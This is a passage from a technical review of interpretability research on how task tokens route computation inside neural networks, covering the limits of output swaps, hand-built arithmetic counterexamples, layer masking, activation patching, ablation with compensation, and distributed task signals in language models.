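Engdahl and colleagues also tested whether task names affected the system. They ran it twice on the 160 ConceptARC tasks, which contain 480 test pairs, once with meaningful identifiers and batches grouped by concept, and once with opaque identifiers and batches that mixed the concepts. The system solved 374 test pairs in each run. It solved every pair in 95 tasks with meaningful identifiers and in 96 with opaque ones. The number of fully solved tasks changed in only three of the 16 concept groups, by one task each.

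The identifiers and the batches changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, as Engdahl and colleagues acknowledge. This is not a serious problem because the score hardly changed, so either factor could have had a large effect only if the other had almost exactly cancelled it. A bigger concern is that the training mixture included ConceptARC data, so the system may have recognised some of the grids despite their opaque names.

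This control is not equivalent to the TRM ablation, because TRM's puzzle number gives access to everything the model learned from the demonstrations, while BDH-CQ was not trained to use identifiers. The comparable intervention on BDH-CQ would be changing the demonstrations, which Engdahl and colleagues did in two experiments on new tasks.

In one experiment, the demonstrations for each task defined a new colour substitution, which the system had to apply to other sequences. It got all 96 outputs right on its first attempt. The test sequences did not reveal the substitution, so the system must have obtained it from the demonstrations.

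In the other, the system had to put the colours of eight bars in order of height. When the demonstrations had at most four bars, it solved none of 24 test grids in two attempts. When Engdahl and colleagues added a demonstration with eight bars and left the test grids unchanged, it solved 13. Here the output clearly depends on the demonstrations, even though no single token identifies the task.

HRM and TRM can also work without puzzle numbers. In its preliminary work, *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* used adapted versions that receive the demonstrations directly and have no table of puzzle vectors. The HRM configuration it examined has about 7.5 million parameters, and the TRM configuration has about 9.5 million. Training such a model on the same puzzles with and without the table would show how much accuracy the puzzle numbers add.

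## Why output changes alone do not reveal the internal route

The Tiny Recursive Model's collapse did not show how the network uses the puzzle number. Further swaps could not show this either, and the same limit applies to any model with a task token.

A trained network with frozen weights defines a function $F(x, t)$, which gives an output distribution for content *x* and task token *t*. Swapping the token compares $F(x, t)$ with $F(x, t')$, and every measure of output divergence is calculated from such values. But two networks can compute the same $F$ in different ways. Every swap then gives the same result in both, however many inputs the researcher tries, so swaps cannot distinguish the two networks.

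People tend to overlook the second premise. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) spells out the contrary assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Models that reason in the same way will make the same predictions, but the converse is doubtful, and a single pair of models that agree while reasoning differently would refute it.

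### Two networks for sums and products

In this example, two inputs *a* and *b* are between 0 and 4, and a token specifies whether to compute their sum or their product modulo 5 (the remainder after division by 5). For 2 and 4, the sum is 6, which leaves 1, and the product is 8, which leaves 3. The sum token has the embedding $(p, q) = (1, 0)$, and the product token has $(0, 1)$.

The late-selection network has an addition block and a multiplication block, each with 25 neurons, one for every possible pair $(u, v)$. Each neuron computes

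$$\text{relu}(\mathbf{1}_{a=u} + \mathbf{1}_{b=v} - 1)$$

where relu is the rectifier and each $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Only the neuron for the actual pair outputs 1. Each block then adds up its neurons by answer, so $S_k$ is 1 if *k* is the correct sum and $P_k$ is 1 if *k* is the correct product. The token enters only at the last step:

$$\text{score}_k = \text{relu}(S_k + p - 1) + \text{relu}(P_k + q - 1)$$

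With the sum token, this reduces to $S_k$.

The early-gating network has the same two blocks, but the token enters every neuron. The addition neurons compute

$$\text{relu}(\mathbf{1}_{a=u} + \mathbf{1}_{b=v} + p - 2)$$

and the multiplication neurons have *q* in place of *p*. With the sum token, a multiplication neuron receives at most $1 + 1 + 0 - 2 = 0$, so that block stays silent. The score for each answer is the total of its neurons in both blocks.

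For inputs 2 and 4, the networks compute the following:

| Network | Token | Addition block | Multiplication block | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late selection | sum | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Late selection | product | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Early gating | sum | 1 | silent | 1 |
| Early gating | product | silent | 3 | 3 |

If the logits are ten times the scores, both networks give the correct answer a probability of 0.9998. They agree on all 50 combinations of two inputs and a token, so they also agree on every swap. A transformer's feed-forward blocks could contain either network, once attention has brought the inputs and the token together at one position.

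Disabling the addition block ruins sums but leaves products intact in both networks, so both have internal routing. The token controls which block runs in one network and which block's result reaches the output in the other.

A third network with the same outputs has no routing between its main parts. It relies on the fact that, modulo 5, every number except 0 is a power of 2: $1 = 2^0$, $2 = 2^1$, $4 = 2^2$ and $3 = 2^3$. Multiplying two numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents. The network has an encoder, an ordinary adder and a decoder. With the sum token, the encoder passes on 2 and 4, the adder returns 6, and the decoder converts 6 to 1. With the product token, the encoder passes on the exponents 1 and 2, the adder returns 3, and the decoder converts $2^3$ to 3. (The encoder can represent 0 as 7 in products, and the decoder can return 0 for any total of 7 or more.)

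All three parts work under both tasks, and disabling the adder ruins both. Some individual neurons in the encoder or decoder may still serve only one task, so whether this network has routing depends on the size of the components examined. Swaps can't show which parts or neurons each task uses.

Training can also produce networks that behave alike but differ internally. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained ten four-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed. Each input had a cue token, six content tokens and a query that repeated one of the six. Depending on the cue, the correct answer was either the token that followed the query's earlier occurrence or the query's partner in a fixed mapping that the model had to memorise.

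Seven models scored above 99% under both cues. In six of them, averaging out the attention heads in three layers badly damaged copying but spared the memorised mapping, while averaging out the feed-forward blocks did the reverse. In the seventh, the memorised mapping also depended on attention. This difference was not visible in the models' accuracy. Their outputs may still differ on the few inputs they get wrong, so they match less closely than those of the hand-built networks.

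### Zeroed embeddings

The argument applies only to replacements for which the networks produce the same outputs. Networks that produce the same outputs for every valid token may produce different outputs for a vector that is not in the vocabulary, such as the zero vector.

The late-selection and early-gating networks happen to agree there too. With the embedding $(0, 0)$, neither lets any result through, so each gives all five answers a probability of 0.2. But suppose the designer changes the last step of the late-selection network, so that each token blocks the other task's result instead of admitting its own:

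$$\text{score}_k = \text{relu}(S_k - q) + \text{relu}(P_k - p)$$

The outputs for valid tokens stay exactly the same, but the zero vector now blocks nothing. For inputs 2 and 4, the network therefore gives the answers 1 and 3 a probability of about 0.5 each. The KL divergence from the sum token's output is 0.69 nats, down from 1.61 before the change.

Here, the effect of zeroing depends on an implementation detail unrelated to the route. If the designer made the same change to the early-gating network, it would also split its probability between 1 and 3. Zeroing distinguishes tokens that admit from tokens that block, at whichever stage they act. Deletion and averaging can also reveal differences between networks when swaps do not, but the researcher still has to show that those differences concern the route.

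### Explanations of a large divergence

If swapping the token changes nearly every answer, the token may activate a separate pathway, select among finished results, or supply parameters to one shared pathway. The three arithmetic networks illustrate these possibilities. The shared interpreter that Roye-Azar and colleagues propose for TRM would be an example of the third.

It can be hard to tell which route a model uses, even after looking inside it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to report one digit of a number *N* written in base *B*. A token *D* gives the digit's position, much as a task token would identify the task. The textbook method divides *N* by $B^D$, rounds down and takes the remainder modulo *B*. Linear probes recovered the quotient $N/B^D$ from the activations at *D*'s position with an $R^2$ of 0.96, so the models appeared to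 follow this method.

Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from *D*'s position with the values from another run. The answer never changed if the other run had a different *N* or *B*, but if it had a different *D*, the model gave the other run's answer 99.84% of the time. The output positions were therefore reading which digit was requested from *D*'s position, not the quotient. In a further search, they found that *N*, *B* and *D* reached the output positions by mostly separate routes. They did not determine how the output positions combine *N*, *B* and *D*, so the models might compute several digits there and select one, or compute only the digit requested.

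A token can also change only the format of the output. If one token makes the model write a sum as a numeral and another makes it write the sum as an English word, swapping them moves nearly all the probability from "1" to "one". The divergence between the two output distributions is then close to its maximum, even though the model may do the addition in exactly the same way under both tokens.

The remaining explanation is general disruption. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives a clear example from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that answered two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the logit difference between the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other questions also had almost no effect. Their activations were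 nearly constant across questions, so zeroing had removed a steady signal that the model needed for any answer, rather than information about which option was right.

Zeroing or deleting a task token can disrupt the model more generally, for instance by removing an attention sink. If swapping in another task's token makes the model perform that task, general disruption is an unlikely explanation, but separate pathways, late selection, shared parameters and relabelling all remain possible.

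### Explanations of a small divergence

Swapping the task identifier may change the output little because the rest of the input already identifies the task. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) gives an example from robot models that receive a camera image and a written instruction. If the image shows a drawer, the instruction is probably to open or close it.

*LangForce* (2026) states the limit formally. With *T* for the task, *X* for the content and *Y* for the correct output in the training data,

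$$I(T;Y \mid X) = H(T \mid X) - H(T \mid X, Y) \leq H(T \mid X)$$

Here $H(T \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about the task that remains after seeing the content. The token cannot provide more information about the correct output than this.

*APT* (2026) shows that the best model that ignores the instruction has a loss at most $H(T \mid X)$, the entropy of the task given the content, higher than the best model that uses it. If the content determines the task in 99% of examples and leaves two equally likely tasks in the rest, this limit is $0.01 \times \ln 2$, or about 0.007 nats per example. *APT* argues that training is biased towards ignoring the instruction in such cases, because that solution is simpler and barely increases the loss.

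*LangForce* goes further and concludes that the model cannot learn to depend on the instruction beyond what the scene already implies. That seems too strong. The limit describes the training data, and a model can still rely on a token that it could have done without. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compared robot models on one suite of tasks with their normal instructions and with a null prompt:

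| Model | Success with normal instructions | Success with a null prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0.0% |

The suite was the same for all three, so the information in the scenes can hardly explain the whole spread. Some of the decline may come from the unfamiliar prompt rather than missing information.

A small divergence doesn't show that the task signal is absent, either. In the same study, linear probes on the late layers identified the category of prompt with over 99% accuracy, even in models whose behaviour hardly varied by category. If a model infers the task from the content instead of the token, it could still have strong internal routing, but swapping the token would change neither the route nor the output.

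The measure may also be too coarse. A robot's success rate, for example, does not show whether it took a different path to the same object. Or the tested inputs may have the same answer under both tasks. Modulo 5, the sum equals the product for four of the 25 input pairs: (0, 0), (2, 2), (3, 4) and (4, 3). A test on only those pairs would show no divergence even in a network that always computes the operation its token specifies.

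### What output tests can establish

Output tests are still worth running first. They require no access to the model's weights or activations, and 50 ordinary runs cover the entire sum-and-product problem. Because the researcher sets the token and keeps the content fixed, any difference in the output distribution must come from the token. This causal evidence rules out every hypothesis in which the model ignores the token. It also implies that at least one path inside the network carries the token's influence to the output, which probes cannot establish.

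Outputs can also make one mechanism more plausible than another, given assumptions about what training tends to produce. If a model gets the same pairs of numbers wrong under both tasks, it is reasonable to guess that a shared component is faulty. But a network with separate components for each task could make the same errors, so the guess depends on those assumptions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this problem underspecification, meaning that several explanations fit the same inputs and outputs equally well. It notes that cognitive scientists turned to brain imaging for a similar reason, to supplement what they could learn from behaviour.

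### Whether internal explanations are unique

Even with access to a network's internals, more than one explanation can fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. They tested every subnetwork and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. Two candidate algorithms also both matched the network perfectly in tests that swapped internal values between runs.

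Here, many explanations fit a single network with known weights, whereas the earlier counterexample involved different networks with the same outputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes such results to overdetermination, in which each of several mechanisms is enough to produce the same behaviour. It recommends more targeted interventions as the main remedy.

The median number of explanations, counted as interpreted subnetworks, rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. The number fell as the networks learned more tasks, up to four. This is mildly encouraging for multi-task models, but these networks had no task token and computed all their tasks at once, with one output for each.

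Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets someone predict and control the model. An engineer who wants to switch off one task needs only some set of components that does so reliably. This works for engineering, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know which of two incompatible mechanisms a network uses.

Simplicity might narrow the choice, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) suggests looking for complete and minimal circuits, which are subsets of the network that account for a behaviour. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, however, preferring the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation.

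Explanations that look different may also describe the same computation. In their main study, Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models, using one copying task with tokens of different frequencies. Circuits from the same model often had quite different connections. Yet connections found for only one frequency band improved performance on the other bands 81–97% as much as on that band, which suggests a common mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test whether circuits are equivalent in each case.

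Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models share an algorithm without having to name it. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 transformer variants of each. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate. They then scored how hard it was to distinguish the algorithms using the models' internal representations, with 1 meaning indistinguishable. The four algorithms that sort the list averaged 0.43 when compared with one another, but 0.01 when compared with the two that count its entries. The method separated sorting from counting well, but the task was artificial and the algorithms were already known.

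The XOR networks are tiny, so their results might not carry over to language models. But Yavuz found a related kind of non-uniqueness in models with one to two billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one with the intermediate answer "Simba" and the final answer "Scar". Patching 12 neurons with values from a question about the intermediate step usually made the models rank the intermediate answer above the final one.

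In many of those cases, the 12 neurons included two non-overlapping subsets that could each cause the change alone. This happened for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. Values from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the correct answer considerably, so some of the effect was general disruption.

A claim about internal routing doesn't require identifying a unique algorithm. For a given network, replacement value and set of inputs, we can determine whether disabling a head harms one task and spares another, even if hundreds of logic-gate interpretations fit that network. This test can understate a head's role if other heads take over when it is disabled.

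## Tests inside the network, and what they found in small models

Intervening on a model's activations can show whether different components matter under different tasks and when the task signal starts to matter. The hand-built arithmetic networks illustrated the difference between late selection, where the signal selects among finished results, and early routing, where it determines near the start which components contribute. Researchers have four main tests for telling the two apart and usually need to combine them.

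### Hiding the task token from some layers

A researcher can find out which layers need access to the task token by hiding it from some of them. *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced this method, called "layer-from context-masking", for translation prompts. A mask stops later positions from attending to the instructions from a chosen layer through the last, so those positions have only the information they received in earlier layers. If that information doesn't include the target language, the translation fails.

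Suppose a 12-layer model works normally when a researcher masks the task token from layer 5 onwards, but fails when the mask starts at layer 4. Layer 4 then gets essential information from the task token, and the later layers need nothing more from it.

The researcher can also mask the task token in the early layers only. If the model still works when it can't read the token before layer 10, its first nine layers can do their work without the task signal. We would expect this result from late selection, and it rules out any early routing that the answer depends on. Finding that the model reads the token early is less informative, because the model could copy the signal to the content positions in layer 2 and carry it unused to a selector in layer 11.

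Darade and Thorat masked layers in both directions in their digit-reporting models, which have 10 layers. The mask hid *D*, the token for the requested digit, from the positions that write the answer. Layer numbers start at 0, and the accuracies are averages over three models:

| Layers in which the answer positions could not read *D* | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 99.83% |
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
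| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |
| all | 32.06% |

The last six layers hardly need access to *D*. Access in layers 0 and 1 alone gives 91% accuracy, but access from layer 2 onwards still gives 73%, so later layers can partly replace the early ones. With no access, accuracy is 32%, roughly what guessing would achieve, because most combinations of number and base allow only three or four digit positions.

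The masking method also affects the result. Darade and Thorat lowered the scores before the softmax, so the attention that would have gone to *D* went to other tokens. In the earlier notation, this changes a head's output from $(1-\lambda)c + \lambda v_{\text{task}}$ to $c$. Li and McClelland set weights to zero after the softmax, which leaves $(1-\lambda)c$. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, the content term is ten times as large with the first method as with the second. Either method may also disrupt the model more generally.

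A model can also learn different parts of a task from one prompt at different layers. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applied these masks to language models that had to infer a two-step task from examples. Past a certain layer, starting the masks later lowered accuracy on the intermediate answer and raised accuracy on the final answer. The paper interprets this as a boundary between the layers where the model learns the first step and those where it learns the second.

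### Switching the task partway through

Activation patching can replace the task signal instead of removing it. The researcher runs the same content with task token A and with task token B, then repeats the A run, replacing the activation at the task token's position with the one from the B run. Patching at the input is equivalent to swapping token A for token B. With a patch at layer 8, the first seven layers receive the signal for task A and the rest receive the signal for task B. The researcher moves the patch to later and later layers until it no longer switches the task.

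Under late selection, the patch should keep working until shortly before the selector, and the output should be the correct answer for task B. Under early routing, it should stop working at a much earlier layer, because any later patch comes after the layers with task B's components have run without contributing.

However, a patch at the token's position can also fail because other positions already hold copies of task A's signal, whether or not they have used it. Copying the whole vector at every position from the run with B wouldn't solve this. It would reproduce the run with B, so the switch would succeed at every layer and the test would be uninformative. The patch has to change only the part of each vector that encodes the task.

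A successful late switch is also ambiguous, because the remaining layers might compute task B's answer from scratch. To check this, the researcher can keep the token set to task A, disable early components that task B normally needs, and then switch the signal to task B in a late layer. If the switch no longer produces task B's answer, those components were probably computing something for task B even when the token specified task A, as late selection implies.

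Darade and Thorat patched only the keys and values that the answer positions read from *D*'s position in layer 1, using replacements from prompts with the same number and base but a different *D*. The models gave the other prompt's answer 67.63% of the time and their original answer 25.11% of the time. Patching every layer had switched the answer almost every time, so layer 1 accounts for much of the effect, but not all of it. Switching rates ranged from 43% to 81% across the three models.

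### Disabling components under every task

The most direct test of internal routing is to disable one component at a time and measure accuracy on every task, using the same content throughout. This gives a table with a row for each component and a column for each task.

Suppose disabling head 3 cuts sorting accuracy from 95% to 40% but copying accuracy only from 95% to 90%. Head 3 may serve sorting in particular, or sorting may just be harder, so any damage affects it more. If disabling head 7 cuts copying to 40% and leaves sorting at 90%, a difference in difficulty can't explain both results. This pattern is called a double dissociation, and neuropsychologists also look for it when they compare patients with damage to different parts of the brain.

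A double dissociation is good evidence of internal routing, but it does not show when the routing happens. Late selection and early routing can both produce it, as in the arithmetic networks.

Li and McClelland did this test on their six-task transformers, which had separate grouping and sorting tasks for shape and for colour. Their best model had one attention head in the first layer and four in the second. The heads usually contributed to several tasks and weren't strongly selective for any one. Some sharing was inevitable with five heads and six tasks. The two ablation experiments covered only attention, so individual neurons could still be selective. Li and McClelland note that earlier work on recurrent networks found highly task-selective units.

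Disabling one head hardly affected any task when the model received the correct output so far, but it made a significant difference when the model generated the whole list itself. An ablation study that only scores the next token could therefore wrongly classify such a head as redundant.

### What the task token does in the list models

Li and McClelland also restricted which tokens each layer could attend to. When the first layer could attend only to the task token and the second only to the next item in the correct output, the model largely kept its performance on grouping and sorting. The items therefore did not need to exchange information in the first layer. In models trained on a single task, which had no task token, the first layer instead attended to other items of the same shape.

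This restriction is a weaker test of the second layer because the mask hides every item a head could copy except the one the model should output next. The model's normal accuracy shows that it can find the right item, but the masked run doesn't show how it does so.

After the first layer, the model's representations of the same items differed between tasks. They clustered by shape in tasks that group or sort by shape first, and by colour in tasks that use colour first. One head in the second layer consistently attended to the first item of the next group in both the grouping and sorting tasks.

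These results suggest that the token changes how the first layer represents the items, and that the second layer then performs much the same operation for several tasks. If so, the token acts more like a set of parameters for a shared pathway than a switch between separate ones. The learned task vectors also fit this account, because related tasks have similar vectors, which would not be necessary if the token only selected one of several unrelated pathways. But the clusters and similarities are descriptive, and patching only the grouping feature would be a stronger test.

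### Patching an intermediate value

A researcher can also test a hypothesis about what a component computes. If the component seems to hold the sum of two numbers, the researcher copies the component's activation from a run where the sum is 7 into a run where the sum is 4. If the hypothesis is right, the final answer should be the one that follows from 7. As with a swap to a chosen task, general damage is unlikely to produce that particular answer.

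Researchers can study routing by making the same patch under each task. Patching a shared step should change every task's answer in the predicted way, while patching a task-specific step should change only that task's answer. In late selection, the network computes a value for task B even when the token specifies task A. Patching only that value should leave the output unchanged, but also switching the task signal late in the network should produce task B's answer for the new value. In early routing, task B's components have not computed a value, so the combined patch should fail.

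Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, used patches of this kind to distinguish two algorithms with identical outputs. They trained a one-layer transformer to compute $a^2 - b^2$ modulo 113. Since $a^2 - b^2 = (a+b)(a-b)$, the model could either square both numbers and subtract, or multiply their sum by their difference.

They used a method that learns which directions in an activation vector hold a given variable, then swaps that part of the vector between inputs. In the attention block, the output changed as predicted in 98% of cases for $a^2$ and 99% for $-b^2$, but in only 1% for $a+b$ or $a-b$. The method has some freedom to fit the data, but the failures show that it does not find every variable it searches for.

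### A double dissociation in a one-layer model

In another experiment, Lepori and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on two tasks, with inputs of the form $[T, a, b, c, N]$. Here *T* is the task token, and the model gives its answer at the position of *N*, a separator. Both tasks depend on $a \bmod 29$. Task 1 also depends on $b \bmod 31$, and task 2 also depends on $c \bmod 23$. The input still includes the number that a task doesn't need, with a random value.

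Circuit probing searches for the weights that compute a chosen variable. With the model frozen, Lepori and colleagues trained a mask that keeps or removes individual neurons within a block. They rewarded masks for which the block's remaining output formed a cluster for each value of the variable, and penalised masks that kept many neurons. They then disabled the neurons in the resulting circuit and measured accuracy on both tasks:

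| Disabled circuit | Task 1 accuracy | Task 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared variable, found using task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Shared variable, found using task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Task 1's own variable | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| Task 2's own variable | 48% | 4.8% |

Disabling the circuit for the shared variable destroyed performance on both tasks, while disabling a task's own circuit harmed that task much more than the other. This is only a partial double dissociation. Accuracy on the less affected task still fell to 48% or less, so the circuits were not cleanly separate.

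The result also applies to only a small part of the model. The two task-specific circuits differed in just one weight tensor of the attention block, so Lepori and colleagues disabled only the circuit weights in that tensor. This is a reasonable way to look for specialised weights, but it means the table describes the part of the network where separation was most likely.

Patching the intermediate values produced predictable answers, not just damage. In the attention block, the output changed as predicted in 93% of cases for each of task 1's variables, and in 93% and 94% for task 2's. In the feed-forward block, it did so in 3–4% of cases, so the variables were present as separate values after attention but not after the feed-forward block.

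Clean separation would be difficult in a one-layer model, because the earlier restriction on first-layer attention applies to the whole model. The task token can't make a head attend to *b* instead of *c*, so any head it doesn't fully suppress will also carry some information about *b* under task 2.

### Misleading probes and erasures

Lepori and colleagues also trained classifiers to read the variables from the activations. Linear classifiers and circuit probing found the variables that each task needed but not the irrelevant one. A nonlinear classifier reliably decoded the irrelevant one too, probably because the activations still held the original number and the classifier, with 256 hidden units, could compute the remainder itself.

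The simpler methods did not find the irrelevant variable, but this is not strong evidence against late selection. An appendix suggests that the variable they looked for in task 1 was *c* modulo 31, whereas task 2 uses *c* modulo 23. If so, the probes did not test whether the model computes *c* modulo 23 during task 1.

Lepori and colleagues then altered the activations until the nonlinear classifier output a different value. They succeeded every time, but the model gave the answer that followed from the new value in only 1.5–3.0% of cases. Altering the irrelevant variable should not have changed the answer, but the model kept its answer only about 2% of the time. The alterations changed the classifier's output as intended but disrupted the model's computation, which is why a patch should count as evidence only if it produces a specific predicted answer.

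Erasing information can mislead in the opposite direction. When they removed all linearly readable information about task 1's own variable, accuracy fell to 2.2% on task 1 and 2.9% on task 2, so the dissociation disappeared. Discussing a related experiment, they explain that a value such as $a^2$ is linearly readable from the identity of *a*. Erasing it therefore requires destroying the input itself. The same problem probably affected the remainders.

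Circuit probing can provide evidence that a model performs a computation, but Lepori and colleagues warn that it can't yet show that a real-world model does not. A circuit may also contain neurons that do other jobs, so in a later test on GPT-2 small they compared the circuit for subject–verb agreement with random sets of the same number of neurons outside it. Disabling the circuit substantially reduced performance, but disabling the random sets did not. This control helps rule out the possibility that disabling any set of that many neurons would have the same effect.

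### Tasks that change in the middle of a sequence

In the models discussed so far, one task token applies to the whole input. Gros (2025), in *Small transformer architectures for task switching*, trained models on number sequences in which control tokens change the task every three to nine steps. The model has to predict the next number. Under *I* it adds one to the last number, under *A* it adds the last two numbers, and under *R* it repeats earlier numbers in reverse order. All sums are modulo 16. The effect of a fourth token, *C*, depends on the current task. Under *I*, it makes the increment one larger, and otherwise it acts as another *A* or *R*.

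A standard 60-layer transformer reached about 45% accuracy on the full set, compared with 6.25% for random guessing. It did better with fewer tasks, scoring 80% on *I* and *A* alone. Gros also tested "expressive attention", which replaces the exponential in the softmax with $z^2/(1+z^2)$, where *z* is the product of a query and a key. This raised the scores to 58% and 99%. Only the model Gros calls the cisformer, which combines expressive attention with separate weights for each position in the sequence, reached about 95% on the full set.

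These results do not imply that transformers are generally bad at switching tasks. The vectors had only 20 numbers each, and the standard transformer had about 240,000 parameters, compared with 1.3 million for the cisformer. But size can't fully explain the results, because the cisformer performed much worse with ordinary attention, and Gros found that adding layers made only a marginal difference.

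A model that ignored the control tokens could hardly reach 95%, so the best model's output depends on them. Gros did not test the internal route. His design would allow a version of the tests above, because different parts of one sequence belong to different tasks. If a researcher changed one control token, the predictions before it should stay the same, and those from there to the next control token should follow the new task.

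Masking would be a poor choice for this design. Gros stores each control token in four extra entries of the number's vector, so masking that position would hide the number too. Changing only those four entries at the input would alter the task signal without altering the number. In later layers, task and number information may mix, and the researcher would again have to separate them.

### When other components compensate

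*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how layers compensate for an ablation in a 7-billion-parameter language model that completed factual statements. It measured each layer's direct effect by converting the layer's output straight into logits, and the total effect by replacing that output with one from another prompt and letting the later layers respond.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, because damage to one layer can spread to others. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Some feed-forward layers that normally lower the logit of the model's top answer also lowered it less, which offset part of the damage.

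The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so McGrath and colleagues were surprised that it could still compensate.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same behaviour for many individual heads in the later layers of several models. If a head directly adds 2 to the logit of the correct token, but disabling it lowers that logit by only 0.5, changes elsewhere have made up for the other 1.5. The repair was usually incomplete, and it occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no attention or feed-forward layers after them. The final normalisation step may account for some of this repair, since it rescales what remains after a head is disabled.

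Compensation can create a false dissociation. Suppose a head contributes equally to sorting and copying, but another head can replace it only in copying. Disabling the first head would then harm sorting and spare copying, even though both tasks normally use it. A double dissociation could also arise this way, but it is less likely because a second head would need a replacement that worked only in sorting. If a task survives an ablation, the model can perform it without the ablated component, but the intact model may still use that component for the task.

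A researcher can reduce this problem by also measuring direct effects under each task, or by disabling the suspected replacement at the same time. The one-layer model of Lepori and colleagues has less room for compensation because only a feed-forward block and normalisation follow the attention block.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, combine ablation with measurements of each head's output in the intact model. They study language models that infer a classification task from examples, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative. One score measures how much a head's output points towards the set of possible labels, and another how much it favours the correct label over the others. They report that ablations affect the ability to recognise the possible labels separately from the ability to choose the correct one.

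This is a dissociation between two functions, not two tasks, because every classification task requires a model to recognise the labels and choose among them. Yang and colleagues also point out a more general limitation, that ablation measures how much a head matters but not how it contributes.

### When the signal is spread over several positions

The clearest examples of a task signal spread over several positions come from language models that infer a task from examples in the prompt. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) prompted three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 with examples of tasks such as finding antonyms. They took the activation at the colon just before the answer, copied it into a prompt with no examples, and checked whether the model could still do the task.

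With 32 examples in the original prompt, the patch recovered at least half of the normal accuracy on most tasks. It recovered less than half on 2 of 14 simple tasks, both involving counting words of a certain kind in a short list. Li and colleagues suggest that such tasks may need intermediate steps that one vector can't restore.

Patching activations from other formatting tokens, such as the letter "Q" before a question, mostly had almost no effect, even though linear classifiers could identify the task from those activations almost perfectly. A researcher who patched the positions with the highest classifier accuracy would therefore see little effect at most of them.

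Longer outputs made the problem worse. When a prompt required several different tasks in a row, the vector at the colon mostly supported only the first task. Vectors for later tasks appeared at the commas between answers, but patching only those vectors did not fully restore the later tasks either.

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, report a more extreme result for Llama-3.2-3B. They used prompts with five examples of one task and patched in activations from a prompt for another task. Patching the last token of the examples, or the first token of the query, did not switch the task at any of the model's 28 layers. When they patched all the example tokens at layer 8, the model switched from repeating a word to writing it in capitals in 96% of 50 tests.

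The title of Cheng and Zhang's paper overstates what they tested, because neither of those single positions was the token just before the answer, where Li and colleagues had the most success. Cheng and Zhang's patch also had to override examples still in the prompt, whereas Li and colleagues added a task to a prompt with no examples. A patch could be strong enough to add a task but too weak to override examples.

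The 96% was also unusually high. Across 56 pairs of tasks, patching the outputs of all the examples switched the task only 16.7% of the time on average, and for 40 pairs the rate was below 10%. Patching never worked between giving a word's length as "5" and giving it as "five", even though these are two versions of the same task. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the activations mainly carry the format of the output, but this is tentative because the samples were small and most of the tasks were simple.

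The patch worked at layer 8, much less well by layer 12 and almost never by layer 16. Researchers would look for this kind of cutoff with a task token, and it suggests that most of the information needed for the answer had reached the answer position by then. It does not show that layer 8 is the best place to intervene, because the paper's method section lists no earlier layer for this experiment.

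Some small models gather information about the task in one place. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), each task is to predict a sequence from a particular Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends on the current one. A head in the second layer averages information about neighbouring pairs across the whole sequence. Its output is a single vector that represents how probable each task is, so a researcher can patch that vector without choosing among the input tokens.

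A task token's signal starts at one position, but the content positions can receive copies of it from the first layer on. One way to change these copies is to run many inputs under both tokens, average the difference in activations at each position, and add that difference during a run with the original token. Averaging should remove most of the differences that depend on particular content and leave mainly the task signal. Other consistent differences between the tasks can remain, so the researcher still has to check that the switched model gives correct answers for the new task.

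## Language tokens in translation and speech recognition

When a translation or speech model mishandles its language token, it often produces text in the wrong language, which software can detect. Language tokens are therefore convenient for studying task signals in models larger than the sorting and arithmetic networks of the previous section.

### Where to put the tag

Johnson and colleagues introduced the target-language tag, mixing all the language pairs in training without changing the network's architecture. A model trained this way can attempt zero-shot translation, meaning translation between two languages that were never paired in its training data.

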